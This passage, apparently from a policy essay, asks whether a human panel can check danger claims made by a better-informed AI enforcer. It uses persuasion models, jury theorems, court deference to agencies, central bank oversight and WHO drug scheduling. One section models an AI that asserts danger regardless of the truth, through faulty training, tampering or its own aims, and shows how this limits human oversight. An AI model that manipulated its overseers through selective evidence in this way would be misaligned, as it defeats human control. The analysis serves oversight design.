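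The body would reject the claims it could not judge, true and false alike, so it would have no ability to tell them apart, even though nobody would call it a rubber stamp in the ordinary sense.

The body may have a better option if the evidence is "hard", meaning that members can verify it once the enforcer presents it. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her but does not know which. She can withhold approval until the agent proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. By doing so, she gets the information that matters most, though she never learns which project is best for her. A listing body could likewise demand proof that a ban would not stop vaccine production. I find this the most encouraging result in the model because members would only have to check an answer, not find one themselves.

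The prospects are worse when the evidence is "soft" and the body has only the enforcer's word. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) describes a well-known result by the economist Wouter Dessein. A decision-maker often does best to hand authority to a better-informed specialist with similar aims, because advice loses information when the adviser has a reason to distort it. When their aims differ considerably, the decision-maker may keep authority and accept noisy advice. A listing body is therefore most useful when the enforcer's unsupported word is least informative.

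### Persuading a body that reasons perfectly

Hard evidence is not enough to judge a danger claim if the enforcer decides which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an adviser who designs the investigation but cannot lie about its results or hide them. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The numbers in that example also work for a listing body.

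Suppose 30 of 100 candidate technologies are dangerous, and nobody yet knows which. The body lists any technology that is at least 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. The enforcer wants as many listings as possible. With no test, each candidate has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the body lists none. With a perfect test, it lists the 30 dangerous ones.

The enforcer does better with a deliberately less accurate test that flags all 30 dangerous technologies and 30 of the 70 safe ones. A flagged technology then has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the body lists all 60.

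| Test | Technologies listed | Safe technologies among them | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Test designed by the enforcer | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The body knows how the test works and why the enforcer chose it, and it reasons without error. Bayes' rule requires only that its beliefs average out to the starting 30 per cent, which they do, because 60 technologies at 50 per cent and 40 at zero come to 30 dangerous ones. Yet the body makes no more correct decisions than it would without the test. If the enforcer submits danger claims for the 60 flagged technologies, the body approves them all, although half are false, so its discrimination between true and false claims is zero.

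In general, if the body's threshold is higher than the starting chance of danger, the share of candidates the enforcer can get listed is the starting chance divided by the threshold. Here this is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. A body that insisted on 90 per cent certainty would list only about 33 technologies, of which 3 would be safe. But a body that fears a catastrophe will want a low threshold. If only 1 in 1,000 candidates is dangerous and the body lists anything with a 1 per cent chance of danger, the enforcer can get 10 per cent of all candidates listed, and 99 out of every 100 listed technologies will be safe. The body might reasonably accept this if it would otherwise have no information, but a more precise test would have prevented most of the mistaken listings.

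Kamenica and Gentzkow's adviser gets all of this advantage from designing the test. If the body could order a more informative test, the advantage would disappear. The model also assumes that the adviser reports the results honestly, which helps the body. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In one of its examples, a central bank issues either its official report or whatever message a political leader wants, and the firm that reads it cannot tell which it has received.

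### When rival advisers bring out the truth

A second adviser is an obvious remedy, but it may be unnecessary. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided that the decision-maker can verify what they present. It finds that competition may not be needed if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows what the parties want and knows which facts matter. Such a decision-maker can infer that a party is withholding a fact because it would weaken that party's case. If the enforcer wants a technology listed and gives no figure for how many people it could kill, the figure is presumably low.

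A body that does not know which figures to ask for cannot reason in this way. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties is not generally enough for such a body, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize the condition by saying that the parties reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known.

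A second adviser with opposed interests also stops the first from benefiting from a blurred test. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, add a defence lawyer to the trial in which 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Alone, the prosecutor would get 60 per cent of defendants convicted, while the defence lawyer would gather no evidence and get everyone acquitted. Together they reveal everything, so the judge convicts only the guilty.

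The same would happen with two AI advisers, one that wants listings and one that opposes them. If the first uses the blurred test, the second gains by retesting the 60 flagged technologies, because 30 of them then come off the list. If the second tries to keep everything vague, the first gains by testing further and getting some technologies listed. Neither can undo what the other reveals, so the testing stops only when the body knows the truth about every candidate.

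This works only if the second adviser can get the same evidence. In Competition in Persuasion, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition is guaranteed not to reduce disclosure, whatever the advisers want, only if each adviser alone could reveal as much as all of them together. In their example, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. If both stay silent, each sells to 25 per cent of customers, and if both publish, each sells to 34 per cent. But a company that publishes alone gets 20 per cent while its silent rival gets 40, so both stay silent. If each could also test the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. A rival AI without access to the enforcer's surveillance data would be much like a company that cannot test its competitor's drug.

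The two advisers must also have no shared reason for secrecy, which is especially hard to ensure when evidence of a danger can help someone cause it. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider a trial that would reveal to terrorists whether the CIA uses torture, which both lawyers prefer to conceal. They give this preference a weight *c*. The preference makes no difference when *c* is below 4, and neither lawyer wants to reveal anything when *c* is above 25. Between those values, the lawyers may leave the judge with any belief that is at least 1/√*c* away from one-half.

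With *c* = 16 and the same 100 technologies, one possible equilibrium leaves the body thinking that 10 of them each have a 75 per cent chance of being dangerous and the other 90 each have a 25 per cent chance. The body lists the 10, and an average of 22.5 of the 30 dangerous technologies stay off the list, even though the two advisers disagree completely about what belongs on it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica say their results also require that tests cost nothing, that any adviser can run any test, and that no adviser has private information at the start. The decision-maker must also be able to process everything the advisers present, so that nobody can hide a rival's evidence under useless material. An enforcer with years of surveillance data violates the assumption about private information, and a panel of busy people is easy to overwhelm with material.

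Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that each adviser can match its tests exactly to its rival's. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that full disclosure does not depend on this assumption when one adviser's gain is always the other's loss. If there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and safe, every equilibrium then reveals the truth even when the advisers run independent experiments, provided at least one of them has a real stake in what the body believes.

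Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding advisers can leave the decision-maker worse off when advisers lose something by disclosing verifiable information. Vaccari (2023) notes that two well-informed rivals lead to the right choice when they would lose too much by misreporting, but that advisers can often misreport at a tolerable loss.

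Consulting more experts may not help when the decision-maker doesn't know which are biased. In a model by the economist Thordal-Le Quement, each expert is either unbiased or always pushes in the same direction, and the decision-maker pays to consult them one after another. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage her from consulting others. As a result, she can end up worse off with more experts available, or even with more trustworthy ones.

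The theory therefore supports using a rival adviser with opposite interests, equal access and evidence that people can verify. It gives much less support to simply asking several AI systems for their opinions. It takes experiments on AI debate to find out whether people can follow an argument between two systems that both know far more than they do.

### How much a panel's votes should count

A listing body might instead try to make up for its members' ignorance by having many of them vote. Suppose a danger claim starts at even odds and the voters' errors are independent. A voter who is right with probability *p* should then shift the odds by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*) towards the side they support. Logarithms turn the multiplication of these factors into addition, so the best weight for each vote is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

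A member who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, and a panel of twenty such members has a combined weight of 8.1. An AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a weight of 6.9, so the panel should overrule it if all twenty members disagree with it. If the AI is right 99.99 per cent of the time, its weight is 9.2 and the panel can never overrule it.

The comparison makes the panel look better than it is, though, because its members will rarely be unanimous. The classical jury formula in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) implies that when all members are equally accurate, only the margin of the vote matters. Overruling the AI at 99.9 per cent takes a vote of at least 19 to 1. If the AI's claim is false, twenty members who are each right 60 per cent of the time will reach that margin about once in 1,900 cases.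 Even a panel that weighed the votes perfectly would have a discrimination of about 0.0005, making it a rubber stamp in practice.

A larger panel does much better. With 100 members, each still wrong 40 per cent of the time, a vote of 59 to 41 is enough to overrule the AI at 99.9 per cent. The panel will reach at least that margin for about 62 per cent of false claims and almost never for true ones. This result depends entirely on the members' errors being independent.

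### When every member reads the same file

Dietrich and List explain why independence is a strong assumption. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. This implies that misleading evidence would almost never lead a large enough jury to the wrong verdict. But if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, the hair can mislead every juror, so adding jurors doesn't solve the problem.

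In the classical model, the truth affects each vote directly, as if each juror had seen separate evidence. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects a single body of evidence, which in turn affects all the votes. The jurors' errors are therefore independent only given the evidence. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

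If each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal reader would, the majority verdict becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader's as the jury grows. But the chance that the verdict is right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the standard of proof is higher than the evidence can support, even a unanimous jury of ten million people cannot meet it.

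Suppose the shared evidence points the right way 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the technology is dangerous. However many members agree, their combined weight cannot exceed ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which is roughly the weight of seven independent members who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A panel that relied on this evidence should not overrule an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, however large the panel.

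If the evidence is the enforcer's own file, the panel's votes add little to the enforcer's claim, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who follow one another. A large panel is still more likely than a single official to notice a flaw that an ideal reader would see in the file, but only if each member has a better than even chance of reading the file correctly. If the file is so technical or so cleverly written that most members misread it, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

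Members can also lose their independence by following each other or by all following the machine, which experiments on groups measure directly.

### How doubt about honesty limits the AI's weight

The weights of 6.9 and 9.2 are based on the assumption that the AI reports what it believes. The author's own calculation below drops that assumption.

Suppose there is a chance *q* that the AI would assert danger regardless of the truth, because its training went wrong, because somebody tampered with it or because it wants the ban for reasons of its own. Otherwise it reports honestly and is right with probability *p*. The likelihood ratio of its claim, meaning how much more probable the claim is if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe, is

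[*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)].

The top of this fraction cannot exceed 1 and the bottom cannot fall below *q*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*q*, however much the AI knows. If *q* is 1 per cent, the claim can shift the odds by a factor of at most 100, which is a weight of about 4.6. A claim from an AI that is 99.9 per cent accurate already has a weight of 4.5, and raising the accuracy to 99.99 per cent adds less than 0.1. If people had no doubt about the AI's honesty, the same improvement would add 2.3.

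A vote of 16 to 4 among members who are each right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 4.9, so it should overrule the AI. The table gives the limit for other values of *q*, assuming an AI that never makes an honest mistake and an independent panel of twenty.

| Chance that the AI asserts danger regardless (*q*) | Maximum weight of its claim | Smallest vote against the claim that outweighs it | Share of false claims the panel would reject |
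|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 13 to 7 | 42% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 16 to 4 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 19 to 1 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | None | 0% |

At *q* = 1 per cent, twenty members would still miss 95 per cent of false claims, because they would seldom agree by a wide enough margin. A panel of 100 would need a vote of only 56 to 44 to reject a claim, and would reject about 82 per cent of false ones. The argument shows that the AI's greater knowledge stops mattering once doubt about its honesty is larger than its error rate, but not that a small panel of amateurs is a good check.

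The stakes can cancel this advantage. These figures assume that the body lists a technology when danger is more likely than not. If it lists anything with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the votes against a claim must overcome another 4.6, and even a unanimous vote of a twenty-member panel is not enough. A panel of 100 would need to vote at least 62 to 38 against the claim, which it would do for about 38 per cent of false claims. A low starting chance of danger has the opposite effect. If only 1 in 100 candidate technologies is dangerous, a claim from an AI with *q* at 1 per cent raises the chance to no more than about 50 per cent.

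Nobody knows what *q* would be for a real enforcer. A good record on claims that people can check does not reduce *q* if a dishonest AI would have the same record. The limit does not apply to evidence that doesn't rely on the AI's word, such as an independent laboratory's result.

### Which assumptions produce the rubber stamp

If the body could be sure that the enforcer was honest and shared its aims, it could sensibly approve everything. The objection to a listing body would then be correct but fairly harmless.

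Dependence on the enforcer's evidence is more dangerous, because it can produce the same behaviour even when the enforcer's aims are quite different from the body's. In both examples, the body does as well as it can with the evidence it has. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, it approves 30 false claims without being deceived about anything, and in the example with α at 0.5, it approves proposals that give it half of what it could have had.

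Evidence is also the easiest part of the arrangement for people to change. A listing body can order its own tests, give a rival adviser access to the data, and keep the enforcer's file from some members until they have voted, though it cannot verify the enforcer's aims by voting on them. The models suggest that even modest independent evidence would be valuable if there is real doubt about the enforcer's honesty, and that enlarging the panel without such evidence would achieve very little.

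## Courts, parliaments, expert agencies and central banks

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a poorly informed principal will approve most of what a well-informed agent proposes. American courts have a long record to compare with this prediction, because judges can strike down decisions by agencies that know far more than they do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employs thousands of scientists and engineers. As Stiglitz (2026) notes in *Deference Realities*, a federal judge works with one to four law clerks, usually recent graduates, and all of them are novices in almost any scientific field. Even so, in most of the counts below, judges rejected about 30 to 45 per cent of the agency positions they reviewed.

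### Chevron and its end

In 1981 the EPA decided that a factory with several smokestacks could count as a single "stationary source" of pollution. The Supreme Court upheld this reading of the Clean Air Act in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and set out a two-step test, which Craig (2025) explains in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the court applied the law as written. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen.

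Courts used a weaker standard, from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), when Chevron did not apply. Under Skidmore, the weight a court gives an agency's reading depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. The two standards resemble the two philosophical views of expert authority. At Chevron's second step, the agency's judgment replaced the court's own, as in Zagzebski's preemption thesis, while under Skidmore the court treats it as one more piece of evidence.

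Forty years later, fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used their case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), to overrule Chevron. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide questions of law independently. Under Skidmore, an agency's view can still inform their judgment, but judges no longer have to accept it because a statute is ambiguous.

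### How often agencies win

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) is the most detailed count from the Chevron years. It covers 1,558 agency interpretations in published federal appeals court decisions that cited Chevron from 2003 to 2013. The courts upheld 71 per cent of them. Agencies won 77.4 per cent of the time when the court applied Chevron, 56 per cent under Skidmore and 38.5 per cent when the court gave no deference.

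*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 per cent.

| Study and type of case | Number | Agency win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker, all interpretations | 1,558 | 71% |
| Goodwin and Holm, all cases | 91 | 57% |
| Older precedent settled the question | 5 | 100% |
| Court found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 21% |
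| Fresh review, all cases | 67 | 64% |
| Fresh review, statute left the agency discretion | 18 | 89% |
| Fresh review, other cases | 49 | 55% |

In Barnett and Walker's figures, agencies won twice as often under Chevron as under no deference, but the standard of review may explain only part of that gap. Judges chose which standard to apply, and they may have refused deference mostly in cases where the agency's position was already weak. The later count supports this suspicion. After Chevron ended, agencies won 64 per cent of the cases that reached fresh review. If the standard alone explained the gap, their win rate should have fallen towards the earlier no-deference rate of 38.5 per cent.

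A high approval rate needs the same caution. Agencies won 93.8 per cent of the time at Chevron's second step, but this doesn't show that judges approved their readings of the law automatically, because judges had already rejected many of the weakest ones at the first step. Courts settled 30 per cent of Chevron cases at that first step, and agencies won only 39 per cent of those.

Craig found that in the first six months after Loper Bright, lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 per cent of the time but upheld more than 60 per cent of other agency actions. Craig thinks courts would have struck down many of those rules anyway, so the 84 per cent is a poor measure of the effect of the change in doctrine.

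### What each side makes of the numbers

Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, and they use their results to offer advocates tactical advice. The Center's companion post, *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, describes the drop from about 70 to 57 per cent as a sign of much more "judicial second-guessing".

In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey draws the opposite lesson from the same drop. Mulvey argues that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed the powers Congress gave them, and that judges are now correcting this. Mulvey has a stake too. The foundation campaigns for limited government, and the Supreme Court report of Loper Bright names Mulvey among the lawyers on the fishing companies' side.

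Lawyers at the Justice Department, who defend agency rules in court, think little has changed. Shaw, in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*, reports that Lindsay Clayton of the department's tax litigation branch told a panel in January 2026 that agencies were still winning about 60 per cent of cases. The government has an interest in presenting its rules as secure. On the same panel, Gil Rothenberg, who used to run the department's tax appeals, said that Chevron had helped the government in many tax cases and that its lawyers would now have less room to argue.

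Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A rate of 57 per cent is well below Barnett and Walker's 71 per cent, but almost identical to the 58 per cent that Stiglitz calculates as the long-run average in the appeals courts. The sample is also only 91 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 per cent. The cases in the two counts also differ in more than the rule judges applied.

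### Whether the rule of review matters

Stiglitz tests the question on a much larger scale, using language models to sort about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. The models were trained on cases that legal experts spent months labelling by hand. The study compares how agencies fared before and after two shifts towards deference, around 1937 and at Chevron in 1984. Some comparisons follow the same judges across the change, so new appointments cannot explain the result.

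Neither shift produced a consistent rise in agency wins. As a benchmark for a meaningful effect, Stiglitz used the average change in an agency's chances of winning if its case moved from one randomly chosen regional appeals court to another, which was 5 percentage points around 1984. All but one of the estimates of Chevron's effect in the appeals courts were reliably smaller than that.

An agency that expects deference can attempt bolder readings of the law, which would hold its win rate steady even if the rule had given it more power. Stiglitz acknowledges this problem but replies that agencies should still keep part of the benefit as extra wins, and that the effect is small even in the first few years, before they had much time to adapt. These points make a large effect on wins less likely, but they leave open how far deference changed what agencies tried to do. According to Shaw, Treasury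 officials have adjusted to Loper Bright by stating the legal authority for a new rule at the start of the document.

Stiglitz's own explanation is that judges are short of time. The agency arrives with a detailed record and competent lawyers, so siding with it takes little work, and judges tend to do so whatever the doctrine. When they care enough about a case to do the work, they can usually find a way to rule against the agency. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft Chevron opinion, and the legal scholar Thomas Merrill suggests he was relieved not to have to engage further with a complicated case.

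If this is right, a listing body's workload and staff may matter more than the standard of review in its charter. Stiglitz proposes testing the idea on sudden increases in judicial capacity, such as the 1978 law that enlarged the appeals courts by about 35 per cent. Aghion and Tirole's model is consistent with this, since an overloaded principal loses real authority.

Evidence that the standard of review changes outcomes is mixed. Barnett and Walker found a large gap in agency win rates between standards in the appeals courts. Earlier research on the Supreme Court found a much smaller gap, with agencies winning 76.2 per cent of cases under Chevron and 66 per cent without deference. The evidence is much clearer that generalist judges often rule against agencies under every standard studied.

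### Refusing is different from being right

Win rates alone, like approval rates, cannot show how well judges tell correct claims from incorrect ones. There is also no independent way to check judges' readings of statutes, because in practice the correct reading is whatever the courts finally hold.

Some of the variation suggests that judges respond to the quality of what they see. Barnett and Walker found that courts upheld 82.3 per cent of long-standing interpretations and 59.8 per cent of those that contradicted the agency's earlier position. A judge needs no technical training to notice that an agency has changed its position, and members of a listing body could check an enforcer's claims for consistency in the same way.

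Other variation depends more on the judges. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* reports that the National Labor Relations Board won 62 per cent of its cases before panels of only Republican appointees, nearly 30 per cent below its rate before all-Democratic panels. A listing body that split along political lines could reject many claims and still be poor at identifying the false ones.

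Overseers can also be wrong about the facts they rely on. One reason the Supreme Court gave for ending Chevron was that the doctrine let agencies reverse their positions as much as they liked. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, examined regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld at Chevron's second step between 2004 and 2024, and found that agencies rarely reversed them. The famous reversals, including several on net neutrality, were unrepresentative.

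### How courts treat agency science

All these figures concern the meaning of laws. A danger claim is mainly a claim of fact, and American judges are much more cautious about overruling an agency on facts. The Supreme Court noted in Loper Bright itself that judges decide the law for themselves, but that the same statute tells them to review an agency's factfinding and policy choices deferentially. They may set aside a policy if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and findings from formal proceedings if they lack substantial evidence.

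Judges take a "hard look" at the agency's reasoning, asking whether it considered the relevant evidence and the obvious alternatives, and whether its explanation connects the evidence to the decision. The classic example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because most manufacturers planned to use belts that drivers could detach and leave undone. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had never considered simply requiring airbags.

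The justices did not need to know how an airbag works to see that gap. A listing body could use the same method on an enforcer that offered only a choice between a ban and inaction, as long as someone could name the missing option.

Judges demand less of agencies when the science is uncertain. Eighteen days before *State Farm*, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983), the US Supreme Court voted 8–0 to uphold an assumption that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used in licensing power plants. The commission had assumed that permanently stored waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Court said, in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

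This is a problem for anyone who hopes a listing body will act like a court. Almost all claims about unbuilt technologies are predictions at the frontiers of science, so judges would defer most on the questions where the enforcer's knowledge most exceeds their own. In its ruling, though, the Court relied on the commission having disclosed the scientific uncertainty and made conservative estimates of the other risks, so its deference was not unconditional.

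The most recent major case goes further towards deference. In 2025 the Court reviewed the Surface Transportation Board's approval of a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the Board for leaving out the environmental effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the line. The justices reversed that decision 8 to 0, with three concurring separately (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The five-justice majority wrote that the governing principle "can be stated in a word: Deference" (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025).

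The ruling may not apply far beyond environmental impact statements, which inform a decision without dictating it. Lawyers also disagree about how much it changed the law. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one.

The line between law and fact can be hard to draw. Hammond (2024) points out in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* that courts use "expertise" to mean an agency's knowledge of how a statute came about, its experience in making policy and its scientific competence, often without separating them. Mulvey, though otherwise confident about the new regime, accepts that courts have not settled how much respect they owe a reading of the law that depends on technical facts.

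Anyone writing a listing body's charter would face this problem. In Goodwin and Holm's count, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the statute left them discretion. A charter that told the body to list any technology "that in the enforcer's judgment poses a grave danger" would probably give most of the body's power to the enforcer. Requiring proof of a stated level of danger would leave the body something to decide.

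### Central banks and the vetoes nobody uses

Central banks are another group of specialists whose decisions affect everyone and whose models few outsiders can follow. Several governments have kept a legal power to overrule them.

In Australia, the government can determine the Reserve Bank's policy if the two cannot agree, but it must put its own reasons and the bank's before parliament. An independent review recommended abolishing this power in 2023, but parliament kept a version of it in its 2024 reforms. Canada's finance minister can give the Bank of Canada a written directive, which must be specific, limited in time and public. Canada adopted this rule in 1967, after a public conflict in which the government tried to force out the bank's governor, James Coyne. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy only in "extreme economic circumstances",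 and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it.

No government has used any of these three powers. Ministers may simply approve the bank's decisions without scrutiny, or the bank may stay within limits it expects them to enforce. The publicity rules may also deter ministers from intervening. A minister who overrules the bank has to defend the decision in public against people with a much better reputation for economics, and financial markets may react badly within minutes.

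These vetoes also have the opposite default from a listing body's vote. A central bank's decision stands unless the government acts, so a government that does nothing in effect approves it. Under the divided arrangement, a technology stays legal unless the listing body acts. Its members could not avoid responsibility by keeping quiet, which may make them more careful, but each time they refused to list a technology, they would also have to fear being blamed for a disaster.

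### The German court that asked for reasons

A ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court shows how non-specialists can challenge a central bank without claiming greater expertise. From 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) bought more than 2 trillion euros of public debt to raise inflation towards its target. German citizens complained that this exceeded the bank's mandate. The European Court of Justice approved the programme in 2018, largely accepting the bank's assessment.

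On 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to do the same. They held, by 7 votes to 1, that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the benefits for inflation against the effects on savers, house prices, public debt and failing companies. They did not say that the purchases did more harm than good. They gave the ECB three months to show that it had done the weighing. If it did not, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part.

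The ECB discussed the matter at its June meeting, published an account of the discussion and allowed the Bundesbank to pass confidential documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July a large cross-party majority in parliament said it was satisfied. The purchases never stopped, and in 2021 the court rejected an attempt to enforce the judgment further.

The demand got the bank to release documents that outsiders had not seen, but it is much less clear that anyone used them to test the bank's judgment. Parliament took less than two months to approve the reasons, and nothing in the episode shows that it would have rejected bad ones. Having to write down reasons constrains a human institution, because officials may discover that they have none or that colleagues disagree. An AI enforcer could write a long, polished justification for almost any claim with very little effort, so a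 listing body that asked only for reasons would learn less than the German judges did.

### Hearings and dismissals

Parliaments mostly oversee central banks by questioning their leaders. The ECB's president appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. Members have only a few minutes each and cannot reverse a decision on interest rates. But the committee commissions papers from outside economists before the hearings, so members do not depend entirely on the bank when preparing their questions. In the United States, the chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year. A law Congress passed in 1978 bars its own auditors from reviewing the Federal Reserve's deliberations on monetary policy.

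Politicians who cannot persuade an expert may try to replace the expert. US presidents can remove members of the Federal Reserve's board only "for cause". In August 2025, after months of demanding lower interest rates, President Trump became the first president to try to dismiss a board member. He announced the dismissal of Lisa Cook over alleged false statements in mortgage applications. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and the courts let her remain in office while the case proceeded.

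A listing body that can replace the enforcer could misuse that power in a similar way. It might remove an accurate enforcer because its claims were unwelcome, and the threat of removal could teach an enforcer to submit only claims its overseers wanted to hear. Making removal very difficult would reduce this danger but would also protect an enforcer that had gone wrong.

### Why the human gap is easier to manage

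Agencies and central banks, unlike the enforcer, have peers who can check their work. Stiglitz notes that judges cannot investigate for themselves and rely on the opposing parties for information. A judge who cannot follow the EPA's model of air pollution can read a brief from an oil company whose engineers understand it. A government that doubts its central bank can ask a former governor or a university economist. Companies that oppose a ban by the enforcer will have a strong motive to find its mistakes, but they may not be able to.

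Central banks also face a public test of their results. The Bank of England has an inflation target of 2 per cent, and its governor must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Anyone can see from the published figures that something has gone wrong, even if they cannot tell why, but a successful ban produces no comparable figure.

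Even hard look review depends on what outsiders already know. In State Farm, the justices could ask about airbags because the agency's own earlier rule had named them as an option. A listing body considering a new kind of DNA synthesizer might have no earlier rule to consult, and the enforcer alone might know that a safer design was possible.

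## Bodies that rule on danger claims: drug schedules, chemical lists and a surveillance court

A few institutions decide whether to accept a better-informed adviser's claim that a particular drug, chemical or person is dangerous, and no restriction follows unless they agree. Their job is closer to a listing body's than the work of judges and finance ministers is, since judges and ministers mostly review decisions others have already made. The nearest match is the system that decides which drugs every country must control.

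### How a drug gets onto the international list

The World Health Organization (WHO) has an Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, made up of pharmacologists, toxicologists and other specialists who do not represent governments. After the committee studies a substance, WHO recommends whether to put it in a "schedule", a list of substances subject to a fixed set of controls. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations body of 53 member states, then votes on the recommendation.

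*Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, explains how much the Commission may decide. Under a 1961 treaty on drugs similar to cannabis, cocaine and opium, it can only accept or reject the change that WHO recommends, by a simple majority of those voting. Under a 1971 treaty on other mind-altering substances, a change needs 36 of the 53 votes. Members must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings under this treaty, but they may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors and choose a different schedule from the one WHO proposed.

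The 1971 treaty therefore comes close to the arrangement in which the adviser supplies the facts and people decide what to do about them.

### Votes without a question asked

In March 2020 the Commission accepted every recommendation from WHO's latest round of reviews and brought twelve substances under control, as WHO (2020) reported. In March 2025 WHO announced that the Commission had again accepted all of its recommendations. In March 2026 the Commission added two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid. According to WHO (2026), investigators had linked both opioids to overdose deaths and found them in fake medicines.

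According to an automatic transcript of the 2026 votes (United Nations, 2026), a WHO official read out a summary of the evidence on each drug, the chair asked whether the Commission was ready to vote, and members raised their signs. The results were 48 to 0 with one abstention, 49 to 0 and 49 to 0. No delegate asked a question before any of the three votes, although the official had acknowledged large gaps in the evidence. Nobody knew how widely people were using the first opioid, and no study in humans had tested how likely people were to abuse the cannabinoid.

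There seems to be no published acceptance rate for the whole history of the system. The nearest thing is in *International cooperation to address global public health harms caused by NPS* (2022), where Poovendran, who works for the WHO committee, said that it had assessed more than 75 new psychoactive substances between 2014 and 2020 and that the Commission had accepted "nearly all" of its recommendations on them. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* puts the number added since 2014 at about 87, and notes that they typically go into the most restrictive schedule before anyone has comprehensive data on them.

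Earlier approvals could be even more casual. *An Historical Analysis of the Scheduling* (Gimenez Corte, 2010) describes how members in the 1960s voted by post between sessions, often leaving no clear record of when they had decided. The official list of September 1966 already included the drug nicodicodine, three months before the Commission met. Gimenez Corte could find no explicit decision to add it. In its report, the Commission said only that the treaty covered the drug automatically, as a derivative of another substance.

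The 2026 votes are hard to classify, though they look like rubber-stamping. WHO had reported its conclusions three months earlier, and governments had submitted written comments. In the United States, FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026) invited the public to comment before the government settled its position. China told the meeting that it had already banned both families of drugs at home. Ghana, however, said its monitoring had not detected any of the three substances, so it presumably relied on WHO's conclusions.

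IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) reports that every resolution at the same session went to a vote because the Commission's tradition of consensus had broken down. Delegates who disagreed on general policy still voted together on the drugs. A careful body would have voted the same way if all three danger claims were true and no government had a reason to protect the drugs. None of the claims is known to be false, so nobody can calculate how well the Commission tells true claims from false ones.

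### Cannabis, where members had evidence of their own

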